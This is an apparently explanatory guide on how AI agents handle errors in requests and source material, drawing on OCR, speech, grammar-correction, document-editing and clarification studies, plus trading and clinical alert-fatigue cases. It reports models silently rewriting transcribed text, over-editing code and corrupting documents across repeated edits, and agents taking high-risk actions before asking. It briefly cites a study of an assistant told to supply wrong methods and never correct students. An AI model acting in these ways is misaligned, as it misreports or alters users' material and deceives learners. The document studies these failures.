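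Teaching can also call for a wrong method, for example when a lecturer wants a faulty program for students to repair. But if a student unknowingly chooses a wrong method, the agent may let them try it, since seeing it fail can be instructive, but should then help them understand why it failed. By contrast, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices debugging code with an assistant that was instructed to supply a wrong method on request and never to correct the student's understanding.

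Users who have a reason for choosing a method that looks wrong often mention it, or the surrounding files show it. For example, the agent doesn't need to object to errors in a folder called "lecture 4, broken examples". If nothing indicates a reason, the agent can raise the problem once. After a reply such as "yes, the old system needs it that way", it doesn't need to raise the problem again for later files of the same kind.

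### The surname deletion

The agent should begin by finding out what the rule would do, which it can do without changing anything. Five rows are enough to show the problem:

| Customer | Email address shared with another row | Under the surname rule | If one row per email address stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Weber | no | deleted | kept |
| Jonas Weber | no | deleted | kept |
| Maria Costa | yes | deleted | kept |
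| Maria Costa | yes | deleted | deleted |
| Lena Novak | no | kept | kept |

Suppose the full table has 2,000 rows and the rule would delete 312 of them. Of these, 288 have an email address that appears nowhere else, and the other 24 form 12 pairs that share an address. Taken strictly, the rule would also keep every row whose surname occurs three or more times, so it would delete two Webers but keep five Smiths, which serves no obvious purpose.

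Next, the agent still checks whether the user has a reason to delete rows by surname. If an earlier message explains that no surname on the list may repeat, that is a good reason, and the agent only needs to ask about the Smiths. If it finds no such message, the user most likely wants to remove duplicate entries.

The agent should then test its own alternative as critically as it tested the user's method. The first names differ in two of the 12 pairs, so these may be couples who share an email address. The other ten look like true duplicates. The agent should also check whether invoices or orders refer to the rows it would delete. If they do, merging the two entries would be safer than deleting one.

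Now it can put the problem to the consultant:

> Deleting every row whose surname occurs twice would remove 312 of the 2,000 customers. About 290 of them look like different people, and the deletion would also remove both copies of any true duplicate. I found ten pairs with the same full name and email address. Shall I delete the newer row in each of those pairs instead? I have not changed the table.

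Meanwhile, the agent can get on with the rest of the request. If the consultant doesn't answer, the agent leaves the table as it is. Some duplicates will remain for another day, but that does little harm compared with losing 290 customers.

If the consultant agrees, the agent deletes only the ten rows. If the consultant instead replies, "No, use my rule, this list is for a test and I have the original," the agent should save a copy, ask whether surnames that occur more than twice should go too, and then delete the rows. The agent still may not see the point of the rule, but the consultant has now chosen it knowing what it does.

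## When an error must be left in place

The consultant's errors so far have all been in the request, which is the agent's instruction. An agent will also find errors in the material a user gives it to work on (text, data or code), and it often has to leave those alone.

In "Email the client Q3_forcast.xlsx", the agent can ignore the misspelling without harm. But suppose the client disputes a deadline, and the consultant asks the agent to copy out the contract clause that sets it: "Q3 forcast due Monday 15 December 2026". The agent must copy both the misspelling and the mismatched weekday and date, because the consultant needs the exact words that the two sides signed. Similarly, a teacher needs to see a pupil's misspellings to find out what the pupil hasn't learned yet.

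Whether an error must be left in place can depend on the instruction. If the user asks the agent to proofread an essay, the agent should correct the errors in it. Other cases are less clear. A user who writes "reply that I am definately free on Tuesday" has supplied wording for the reply, but almost certainly wouldn't want the misspelling sent. A useful test is whether anyone will rely on the output as evidence of what the source contained. If so, the error should stay. When the agent can't tell, it should usually keep the error, since a reader can correct a misspelling later but may never learn of one that the agent removed.

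### Transcription and quotation

When an agent transcribes or quotes a text, it should copy the errors. If a reader might blame the agent for one, it can add "sic" (Latin for "thus") in square brackets. If a letter has a misspelling in every line, one note at the top is easier to read than a "sic" after each error. Some style guides let writers silently correct an obvious printer's error when they quote a modern book. That is reasonable when readers need only the meaning, but not when the agent is quoting a contract clause.

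Models often fail to copy errors. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, planted errors in 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, changing about 5% of the characters. They then asked 15 systems to transcribe images of the pages. Two were conventional programs that recognise text character by character, and the rest were language models that accept images. In English, scrambling the inner letters of some words raised the conventional programs' error rates by less than 0.2 percentage points, and that of the worst language model, InternVL3.5-4B, by 6.9. When the conventional programs got a scrambled word wrong, they never produced the correctly spelled original. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 24% of such cases, and olmOCR-2, a model specialised in reading documents, in 59%.

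Gemini 3 Flash never restored a scrambled word, so a language model can avoid correcting them. Scrambling some words also led to more mistakes in the others. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.4% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words wrong on pages with scrambled words.

Lee and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-4B read one highlighted word at a time. It restored 4.9% of scrambled words. The rate was as high as 10% for six-letter words and zero for words with eight or more letters. Because the model on average gave altered words more attention (the weight a model places on part of its input), they conclude that it detects the error and rewrites it anyway. Their own breakdown suggests instead that the model may not have registered the misspellings it corrected. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter whose internal representation had changed least, and that quarter received slightly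 less attention than the others.

An instruction to preserve errors does not always work. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested models on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship, which investigators use to document human-rights abuses. The prompt told the models to preserve the original spelling. Qwen 3.6 nevertheless corrected "avejas", though it kept "permamentes". "Avejas" could be a misspelling of *abejas* (bees) or a typing error for *ovejas* (sheep), so a silent correction could hide an ambiguity that a historian would want to resolve. Gardella and colleagues describe such cases but do not count them. Returning to conventional software would mean more errors overall, because Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.7%, against 5.7% for the best conventional program.

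Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe students' calculus answers before a model marked them. GPT-4.1-mini sometimes corrected the students' mathematics as it transcribed. After the researchers added an instruction not to correct errors, this still happened in just under 2% of samples. They don't report how often it happened before. A student whose mistake is corrected this way may get marks for a step they got wrong, and no explanation of the mistake.

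A more literal recogniser can introduce new errors. *Show, don't tell* (2026) discusses a pupil's handwritten misspelling of "donut". A whole-word recogniser outputs "donut", so the teacher never sees the mistake. A letter-by-letter recogniser misreads the "d" as "cl" and outputs "clounut", adding an error the pupil did not make.

When models transcribe or clean up historical texts, they tend to replace what is written with what they predict such a text would contain. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), a model asked to clean up a transcript changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores", and every pipeline scored worse with this clean-up step than without it. Models can also make a text look older. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that GPT-4o inserted archaic characters in 59% of files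 of eighteenth-century Russian print. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that transcribed and standardised birth certificates in one step could invent middle names for people who had none. An agent should therefore transcribe literally first and save any tidied version as a separate file.

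### Recorded speech

Speech recognition software makes similar corrections. In *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025) ran WhisperX, a transcription program, on podcasts containing 5,300 slips of the tongue that linguists had already labelled. Some speakers had mispronounced a word, and others had said the wrong one, such as "username" for "password".

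| Slip | Transcript has the intended word | Transcript has what the speaker said | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mispronounced word | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Wrong word | 43% | 31% | 26% |

A program sorted the transcripts into these categories and was right about 85% of the time, so the 2% is approximate. Alderete and colleagues count both of the first two outcomes as accurate. That works for someone searching a podcast for a topic, but a court that needs to know what a witness said should count only the second outcome.

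Hesitations also disappear from transcripts. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that only 7% of Whisper's transcripts for a dataset about hesitant speakers contain any filler such as "um". The researchers had to infer the hesitations from gaps in the timestamps. Whisper has no setting for keeping fillers. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that a prompt can make it keep more of them, but often also makes it add words nobody said.

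Whether a cleaned transcript is better depends on what it is for. In the dictation tests in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Gemini's clean-up setting cut the error rate from 6.9% to 3.9% when transcripts were compared with the script speakers were reading. The default setting did better against the words they actually spoke, with an error rate of 3.7% compared with about 4.7%. This second comparison may favour the default, since the researchers drafted the record of spoken words from the output of systems that do not clean up.

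An agent transcribing testimony or a language learner's exercise should keep the false starts, though it should drop them from a dictated email, where the user just wants the message. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish lessons, warns that speech recognisers may replace a learner's wrong form with the presumed right one. If the only available software does this, the agent should not call the transcript verbatim.

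### Translation

A translator can seldom reproduce a misspelling, and usually has no reason to, but factual errors can be carried over. If a witness says that a meeting took place on Monday 15 December 2026, the translation must keep the weekday and date, with a translator's note that the date is a Tuesday. The mistake may affect how much a court trusts the witness.

If the user wants to publish the translation as their own text, the error could mislead their readers. A museum, for example, does not want foreign visitors to read the wrong opening hours in its translated brochure. The agent should tell the museum about the error so that it can correct both versions. If the agent corrected only the translation, the two brochures would contradict each other.

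An agent should be especially reluctant to correct contracts. A translator who reworded the payment formula in *Chartbrook* to match either side's reading would have decided the dispute for anyone who relied on the translation. The agent should keep the formula as close to the original as the other language allows and explain the difficulty in a note.

### Data entry

Suppose the consultant asks the agent to enter last year's invoices into a spreadsheet, and one of them reads "14 days at €350, €4,200 in total". The client has already received and paid this invoice, so its figures are a record of what happened, whereas the same contradiction in the draft invoice was a reason to ask before sending. The agent should check the invoice again in case it misread a digit, then enter 14, 350 and 4,200 and note the mismatch on a separate list. If the spreadsheet calculates totals by formula, it will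 show €4,900, so the agent needs another column for the total as invoiced.

Figures calculated from the records are different, because they are supposed to match the records. In an example from *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), an analyst asks an agent to correct a state's monthly electricity total. The workbook has 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the source records imply 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, the chart in the accompanying slides and any conclusions that depend on the total, but must leave the source records untouched. The paper calls it under-editing to update only the workbook, and over-editing to rewrite the records as well.

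### Code

Some misspellings in code have to stay because other programs depend on them. A browser can use a field called "Referer" to tell a site which page the user came from. The standard for web traffic has kept this misspelling since the 1990s because existing software expects it. A later field, "Referrer-Policy", is spelled correctly, so an agent that made the two consistent would break one of them. The agent might not notice, because a server normally ignores a field it does not recognise.

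In the grid program from the diagnosis experiments, the agent could change either the call to `to_back` or the definition of `to_backt`. If another program already calls `to_backt`, changing the call is the only safe option, so the agent should search for other uses before renaming anything.

Tests can also contain deliberate errors. A spelling checker needs a test file with "recieve" in it, and programmers often write a test before the feature it checks, so the test fails until the feature exists. The agent should leave such tests alone and report any that fail. If the user wants every test to pass, the agent should change the program, and ask before changing a test that looks wrong.

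Models tend to change more code than a repair needs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) compared their bug fixes with the smallest known repair. GPT-5.5, at its High setting, fixed 82% of the programs on the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Each extra change risks "correcting" a name that something else relies on.

### When the user asks for corrections

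An agent asked to correct errors in a text should still preserve most of it. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) asked seven models to fix the grammar and spelling of English sentences, mostly written by language learners. With a plain instruction, often fewer than 45% of a model's edits matched those of human annotators. Some of the other edits may have been acceptable alternatives, but many replaced good wording with synonyms or rephrased whole clauses.

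Telling the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised the overall scores of six of the seven by 1.1 to 10.9 points, but the share of real errors they corrected fell by 6 to 22 points. This resembles the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms in the error-detection tests, although the score here deliberately gives more weight to avoiding wrong edits. Giving a model several sentences at once also reduced unnecessary changes. With both this and a refined prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on a standard test, close to the 78.70 of the best single model trained for the task.

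If a history student quotes a soldier's misspelled letter, an agent proofreading the essay should correct the student's own sentences but leave the quotation as the soldier wrote it.

### Damage over many edits

Models also change material when they are not correcting anything. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every editing task comes with a second task that reverses it. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits, and scored how much of the original content was still correct after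 each round trip.

The table gives results for four of the 19 models. A critical failure is a loss of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure within 2 edits | Runs with a critical failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
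| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% |

The first three models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 lost about 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Four GPT models did worse when they could use tools to read, write and run files, although they had only a basic set. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000.

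DELEGATE-52 measures unintended damage. A model that "fixed" a figure while merging the ledger would also lose points, but the score would not show that the change was a deliberate correction. The benchmark is also a stress test, since few users split and merge the same ledger ten times. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, by the same research team, points out that the benchmark does not measure whether users got what they wanted, and that commercial products can add checks that reduce the damage. Newer models may also do better, since only 16 months separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.4.

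The results are still informative about changes that users don't see. A user who checked GPT-5.4's work after the first round trip would have found no critical failure in 86% of runs, but more than half of the runs had had one by the tenth. Damage from the strongest models is also harder to spot. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice from a shorter file, while the strongest mostly left the content in place but made it wrong, so the ledger could have the right number of entries and some wrong amounts.

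### Comparing input with output

An agent can catch many unrequested changes by comparing its output with an untouched copy of the input and checking that the instruction requires each difference. It should have a program list the differences, because a model that rereads its own work may miss the same errors again. The instruction may require a change directly or as a consequence, as when correcting the electricity total means the chart must be redrawn. The agent restores the original wherever the instruction doesn't require the change. If it still thinks the original is wrong, it can tell the user.

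*WordInferBench* (2026), which tests agents that edit Word documents, applies a similar standard. An output passes its preservation check only if the program finds no changes in the parts it examines that should have stayed the same. The benchmark scores the requested changes separately. An agent should check those too, since an untouched file would pass the preservation check.

Some tasks change the input too much for the agent to compare it directly with the output. After splitting a ledger, the agent can check that every transaction appears exactly once with its original date and amount. For a translation, it can compare the names, dates and figures. A transcription from an image has no input text to compare with, but the agent can run a conventional text-recognition program and recheck the image wherever the two transcriptions differ. Many differences will be the program's mistakes, but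 any words the agent silently corrected should also show up as differences.

The customer table is an easier case. If the consultant has agreed to the deletion of ten duplicate rows, the comparison should show ten missing rows and no other difference. If it also shows that a customer named Webber has become Weber, or that a postcode has lost its leading zero, the agent should put the original value back.

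## Telling the user and asking the user

An agent can compare its output with the original to learn what it changed and which errors it left alone, but the user knows neither until the agent reports it. A user who misses the flag, misunderstands it or dismisses it out of habit is no better off than after a silent correction, so the agent has to word the flag carefully.

### Wording a disclosed correction

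A disclosed correction should name what the user wrote, what the agent did instead, and how to reverse it. Suppose the consultant has settled the date of the call and the agent holds outgoing email for 15 minutes. It could write:

> There is no file called Q3_forcast.xlsx, so I attached Q3_forecast.xlsx. The email goes out at 10:15. You can reply "stop" before then if you meant a different file.

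If the agent wrote only "I attached Q3_forecast.xlsx", the consultant could easily assume that everything went as requested. "I fixed a small issue in your request" is worse, because the consultant learns that something changed but has to find out what. The way to reverse the correction must also still work when the user reads the note. Once the email has been sent, the agent can offer to send a second one with the right file, but it should not call that an undo.

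Search engines offer a familiar example of correcting an error and telling the user. Someone who searches Google for "quarterly forcast template" may see "Showing results for quarterly forecast template" and, below it, "Search instead for quarterly forcast template". The first line discloses the correction, and the second is a link that reverses it. When the correction is less certain, Google can keep the results for the words as typed and add "Did you mean", which carries out the request as written but flags the possible error.

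This form works well for searches because the user can undo a wrong correction with one click, and because the notice appears above the results it concerns. An agent's note may be in the ninth paragraph of a report that the user opens the next day. The note is more likely to be useful at the top of the report, or beside the attachment in the draft.

Some corrections don't need a note. If the consultant types "surmane" and the agent reads it as "surname", the agent does what it would have done if the word had been spelled correctly. A note is worth the user's time when the correction affected which file, date, amount or record the agent used.

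### Wording a query

A query should name the conflict, offer the candidate readings and hold only the affected step. Each interruption has its own cost, so the agent should put the questions about the date and the invoice in one message:

> I need two answers before I can send the email and the invoice. Both drafts are ready.
>
> 1. 15 December 2026 is a Tuesday. Should I propose the call for Monday 14 or Tuesday 15 December?
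> 2. 14 days at €350 come to €4,900, but you gave a total of €4,200. Which is right?
>    (a) 14 days at €350, €4,900 in total
>    (b) 12 days at €350, €4,200 in total
>    (c) 14 days at €300, €4,200 in total
>    (d) 14 days at €350 less a €700 discount, €4,200 in total
>
> A reply such as "Tuesday, b" is enough.

The consultant can answer from a phone without reopening the request. The message does not mark any option as the default, so the consultant has to choose one. If the agent instead asked "The date and total look wrong, shall I go ahead?", a reply of "yes" would not settle either question.

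The agent has to hold the whole email because the date is in it. It could send the forecast now and propose the call later, but the consultant asked for one email. The invoice is separate, so if the consultant answers only the second question, the agent can send the invoice and keep holding the email. The question about the customer table takes more thought and is less urgent, so it can go at the end or in a separate message.

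### Faulty requests with and without questions

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle faulty requests when they can ask the user questions and when they can't. They used 200 operating-system and database tasks and 150 web-service tasks, each of which at least two of three reference models had solved in its original form. Language models then rewrote the requests to introduce one of four kinds of fault. The table shows how far success fell, relative to the original requests, when agents could not ask questions.

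| Fault | Example | Fall, systems and databases | Fall, web services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Chat about technology shares comes before the real question | 43% | 18% |
| Premise | The user asks about films from a festival that does not exist | 41% | 34% |
| Parameter | The user asks how often Brazil scored "during the game" without giving the date | 51% | 20% |
| Expression | "When deciding methods" replaces "when the Method is decision" | 46% | 7% |

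These are averages across the seven models. The paper's headline figure, a fall of about 40%, fits only the first group of tasks. The paper gives an average fall of 12.6% for expression faults on web services, but this counts three models' improvements as falls. With the signs corrected, the average fall is 6.8%.

The falls also partly reflect how the researchers made the faults. They told the models that rewrote the requests to produce versions that an agent could solve only after asking the user. If the table contained several Brazil games, even a highly skilled agent couldn't know which one the user had in mind. Of the four examples, only the non-existent festival is an evident error. The missing date is a gap, and the chat about shares is a distraction.

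In a further condition, agents could use five clarification actions. Applied to the consultant's request, these might read:

- asking for a missing detail: "What time should I propose for the call?"
- offering options: "Do you mean Monday 14 or Tuesday 15 December?"
- proposing a solution: "There is no Q3_forcast.xlsx, but I found Q3_forecast.xlsx. Shall I send that?"
- confirming a risk: "This would delete 312 customers. Do you want me to go ahead?"
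- reporting a blocker: "There is no file called Q3_forcast.xlsx."

The last of these leaves the user to find the solution, so it suits cases where the agent has none to suggest. The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the four faults.

| Model | Systems and databases: original | Faulty, no questions | Faulty, questions allowed | Web services: original | Faulty, no questions | Faulty, questions allowed |
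|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 51 | 63 | 72 | 47 | 47 |
| GLM-4.7 | 88 | 48 | 57 | 80 | 64 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 47 | 59 | 74 | 51 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 46 | 59 | 42 | 41 | 39 |
| Qwen3 | 92 | 50 | 68 | 69 | 61 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85 | 50 | 64 | 85 | 62 | 58 |
| Llama 4 | 58 | 30 | 44 | 67 | 59 | 5 |

(The paper gives two sets of scores for GPT-5.2 on systems and databases. The table uses the set that agrees with the paper's calculation of the falls.)

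Being able to ask the user helped every model on system and database tasks, where an agent can list files and inspect tables. Success rose by an average of 19 percentage points for missing details, 15 for unclear wording, and 9 each for false premises and distractions. That order makes sense, since one answer can supply a missing date, while an agent has to doubt a false premise before it thinks to ask about it. Only Llama 4 came within 20 points of its score on the original requests.

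On web services, where an agent sees only the replies to its calls, average success fell by 16 to 25 points, depending on the fault. Nearly all of the drop was in three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 and Qwen3. The other four models' scores changed by about one point on average, and some went up. Bao and colleagues, who call this result a "Clarification Paradox", nevertheless describe the drops as universal.

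The paper's examples suggest that the questions were not the main problem. In one, a model that had written valid calls without the clarification option wrote malformed ones when it had the option. In another, a model gave up after a service returned an error, without having asked the user anything. Scores of 3% and 5% also look more like the result of malformed calls than of confusion caused by users' answers. So the result is a reason to retest an agent after giving it a way to ask, but weak evidence that asking does harm wherever the agent can't inspect the system.

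Bao and colleagues also measured how often agents took a high-risk action before asking or refusing. For false premises and missing details on systems and databases, agents did this in about 70% of the tasks where such an action was possible. The rate was about 40% for distractions. Some of the actions behind the 70% figure may have been reasonable, because an agent was counted as unsafe even if it resolved the doubt by checking the database instead of asking. The result still agrees with the ConInstruct experiments.

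### Simulated users

The users in these experiments were language models playing five personalities. Agents did worst with the "avoidant" user, who answers vaguely and won't commit to anything. They solved 57% of tasks with this user, 67% with the "rational" one and 70% with the "spontaneous" one.

Each simulated user received the original request along with the faulty one and was instructed never to change or add to the original, so it always had the right answer. Real users skim, and they may have forgotten which day they agreed with the client, or may realise when asked that they never decided. Two people labelled the personality behind 198 of the simulated replies and were right 87% and 81% of the time. This shows that the personalities are recognisable, but not that people who delegate work behave like them.

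If the consultant avoids the questions by replying "whatever works", the agent can treat this as permission to choose between Monday and Tuesday, but not as a decision about what the client owes. It should send the invoice question again in a separate message.

### Asking before every change

An agent can't ask about an error it doesn't notice. *SABER* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring the user's confirmation before any action that would change something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, whether or not anything looks wrong. A second model examines each action the agent proposes. If the action needs confirmation, the second model describes it in plain language, with its conditions and effects, and asks the user to confirm. The agent then goes ahead or revises its plan, depending on the answer. Searches and other harmless steps run without a question.

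The main tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. Only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps changed anything, so a user would have to confirm about one step in six. Each extra or missing state-changing action, compared with a correct solution, was associated with a drop of more than half in the odds of success, and up to 96% for some models. Extra or missing searches had a much smaller effect. This difference is partly due to the scoring, because success in τ-bench depends mainly on the final state of the database, which an extra cancellation changes and an extra search does not.

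With the safeguards, the open model Qwen3-Thinking improved from 49.3% to 63.3% on the airline tasks and from 64.3% to 71.6% on the shop tasks. GPT-5 gained 17.3 and 3.1 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 4.7 and 5.0. On a version of the airline tasks with mistakes corrected, Qwen3-Thinking rose from 58.5% to 78.2%. Not all of this came from asking, because SABER also reminds the agent of the rules just before each change and trims old material from the conversation. Tested separately on the corrected airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about 10 points.

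When the tasks were corrected, 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions turned out to lack information the agent needed. For example, one customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file. A confirmation that names the card would let the customer catch a wrong guess, if they read it.

The simulated customer, played by Claude Sonnet 4, read every request for confirmation, but people may stop reading them because they soon learn that the answer is nearly always yes. For the consultant's request, SABER would ask before sending the email, issuing the invoice and deleting the rows, and it would ask the same questions if the request had no errors. The user therefore can't tell from the questions which change deserves attention. Finance has a long record of how people respond to such confirmations.

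### One share for ¥610,000

On 8 December 2005, the staffing firm J-Com's first day on the stock market, a trader at the Japanese brokerage Mizuho Securities meant to sell one J-Com share for ¥610,000. He instead placed an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each (The Japan Times, *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld*, 2013). The trader's system displayed a warning, which he overrode, and the exchange began to execute the order. Mizuho tried to cancel it at once, but a fault in the exchange's software blocked the cancellation.

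The order covered more shares than J-Com had issued. According to Euromoney's *Japan*, Mizuho had to pay ¥912,000 a share to close its position. It lost ¥40.7 billion in total.

The order had the two correct numbers in each other's places. The intended order and the one entered both came to ¥610,000, so checking the total would not have caught the error. A useful warning would have had to use a fact from outside the order, as in "You are offering more shares than J-Com has issued".

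Mizuho sued the exchange, and in 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded it about ¥10.7 billion. InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange* (2009) reports that the court put 70% of the blame on the exchange. Since 70% of the whole loss would have been about ¥28 billion, the court must have applied that split to only about ¥15 billion of it, presumably the part that arose after the exchange should have stopped trading. Mizuho therefore bore almost three quarters of the total loss.

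The High Court upheld the award in 2013, holding the exchange responsible for failing to suspend trading promptly. Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. (“TSE”)* (2015) records that the Supreme Court then rejected appeals from both sides. The trader's mistake and the ignored warning did not excuse the exchange, but they cost Mizuho a lot of money.

### 711 warnings

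A trader at Citigroup's London brokerage made a similar slip on 2 May 2022, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. One unit cost about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

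The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that normally multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted −1 for the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A warning box then opened with 711 messages, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Most of the messages concerned single shares in the basket. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, adds that the one warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. A trader who scrolled through some 40 screenfuls to reach it would have learned only that the system could not calculate the total because it lacked market data.

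The box offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and these removed $248 billion of orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion.

The trader cancelled the rest of the order fourteen minutes later, after noticing an unexpected figure in a separate risk system. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and several European indices had briefly dropped. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

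The long list was obviously bad design, but the final box is more troubling for anyone who designs flags. It was short and showed a correct figure, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The notices do not explain why the trader accepted it. One likely reason is that the same kind of box also appeared before ordinary trades. The box also gave the total with nothing to compare it to. A message such as "You entered 58,000,000 units, worth $444 billion. Did you mean $58,000,000?" would have shown the entry beside its probable correction.

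Warnings to other people did not help either. The desk covering for the usual monitoring team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on, although it was calling people around the bank to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team did not email about the incident until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

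The hard blocks worked because they did not depend on anyone reading them. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the value of a whole basket since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion at the time of the error. London had no such limit and added one 11 days after the error. For an agent, the equivalent is a cap on payments or deletions that the user sets beforehand and the agent can't lift by itself. Such a cap is suited to mistakes that would be too harmful to allow even once.

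### How often doctors override alerts

Clinicians often override warnings too. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy, an interaction or an unsuitable dose. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research on these alerts in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Researchers call the habit of dismissing frequent warnings alert fatigue.

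Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, ranging from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. Clinicians overrode the kidney alerts just as often as the allergy alerts, although most of the kidney alerts were worth heeding and most of the allergy alerts were false alarms.

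A developer can look for the same pattern among an agent's flags by recording how often users dismiss each kind and checking whether a sample of the dismissals were right. If users rightly dismiss nine in ten flags about unusual weekdays, the agent should stop raising them, or at least stop pausing work to raise them.

### The EU payee check

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before a customer authorises a euro transfer. The payer's bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the account and reports one of three main results:

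- a match, so the customer can simply carry on
- a close match, in which case the customer sees the name on the account
- no match, with a warning that the money may go to someone else

The customer can still pay after a warning. But the check differs from the warnings in London in nearly every respect that seems to have mattered there. It concerns one fact, appears while the payment can still be stopped, and goes to the person who knows whom they meant to pay. In *Studco*, the warnings went to the credit union instead of Studco, which could have recognised the problem immediately.

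The middle result is especially useful because a customer who typed "Jon Weber" and sees "Jonas Weber" can quickly tell whether that is the right person. That would be much harder if the bank reported only that the details were wrong. The agent in the consultant's folder can handle names in the same way, saying nothing when a file matches exactly, showing the name when there is one close match, and asking when there is none.

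False alarms are the main threat to the check. Many businesses trade under a name that differs from the one on their bank account, so customers will see warnings about correct payments. If they see too many, they may come to treat "no match" as the London trader treated the final confirmation. To tell whether this is happening, one would need to know how many warnings customers see, how many people pay anyway, and how many of those payments go to the wrong account.

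### One flag for each cause

Citigroup's 711 warnings had a single cause, a number in the wrong field. An agent that checks items one at a time can easily produce the same kind of list. Suppose the consultant asks it to prepare 60 invoices, and 45 of them show a total that does not match the days and the rate. Forty-five separate queries would be unbearable. If the agent looks for what the 45 have in common, it may find that the consultant raised the daily rate in January and forgot to update the totals. It can then ask one question:

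> On 45 of the 60 invoices, the total uses the old rate of €350, although the invoice gives the new rate of €380. Shall I recalculate all 45 at €380? I've attached a list of them.

Grouping can hide an unusual case. If a 46th invoice bills 140 days where the timesheet has 14, the agent should raise it separately, above the question about the rate. Otherwise the consultant may well approve the whole group without opening the list and miss the error.
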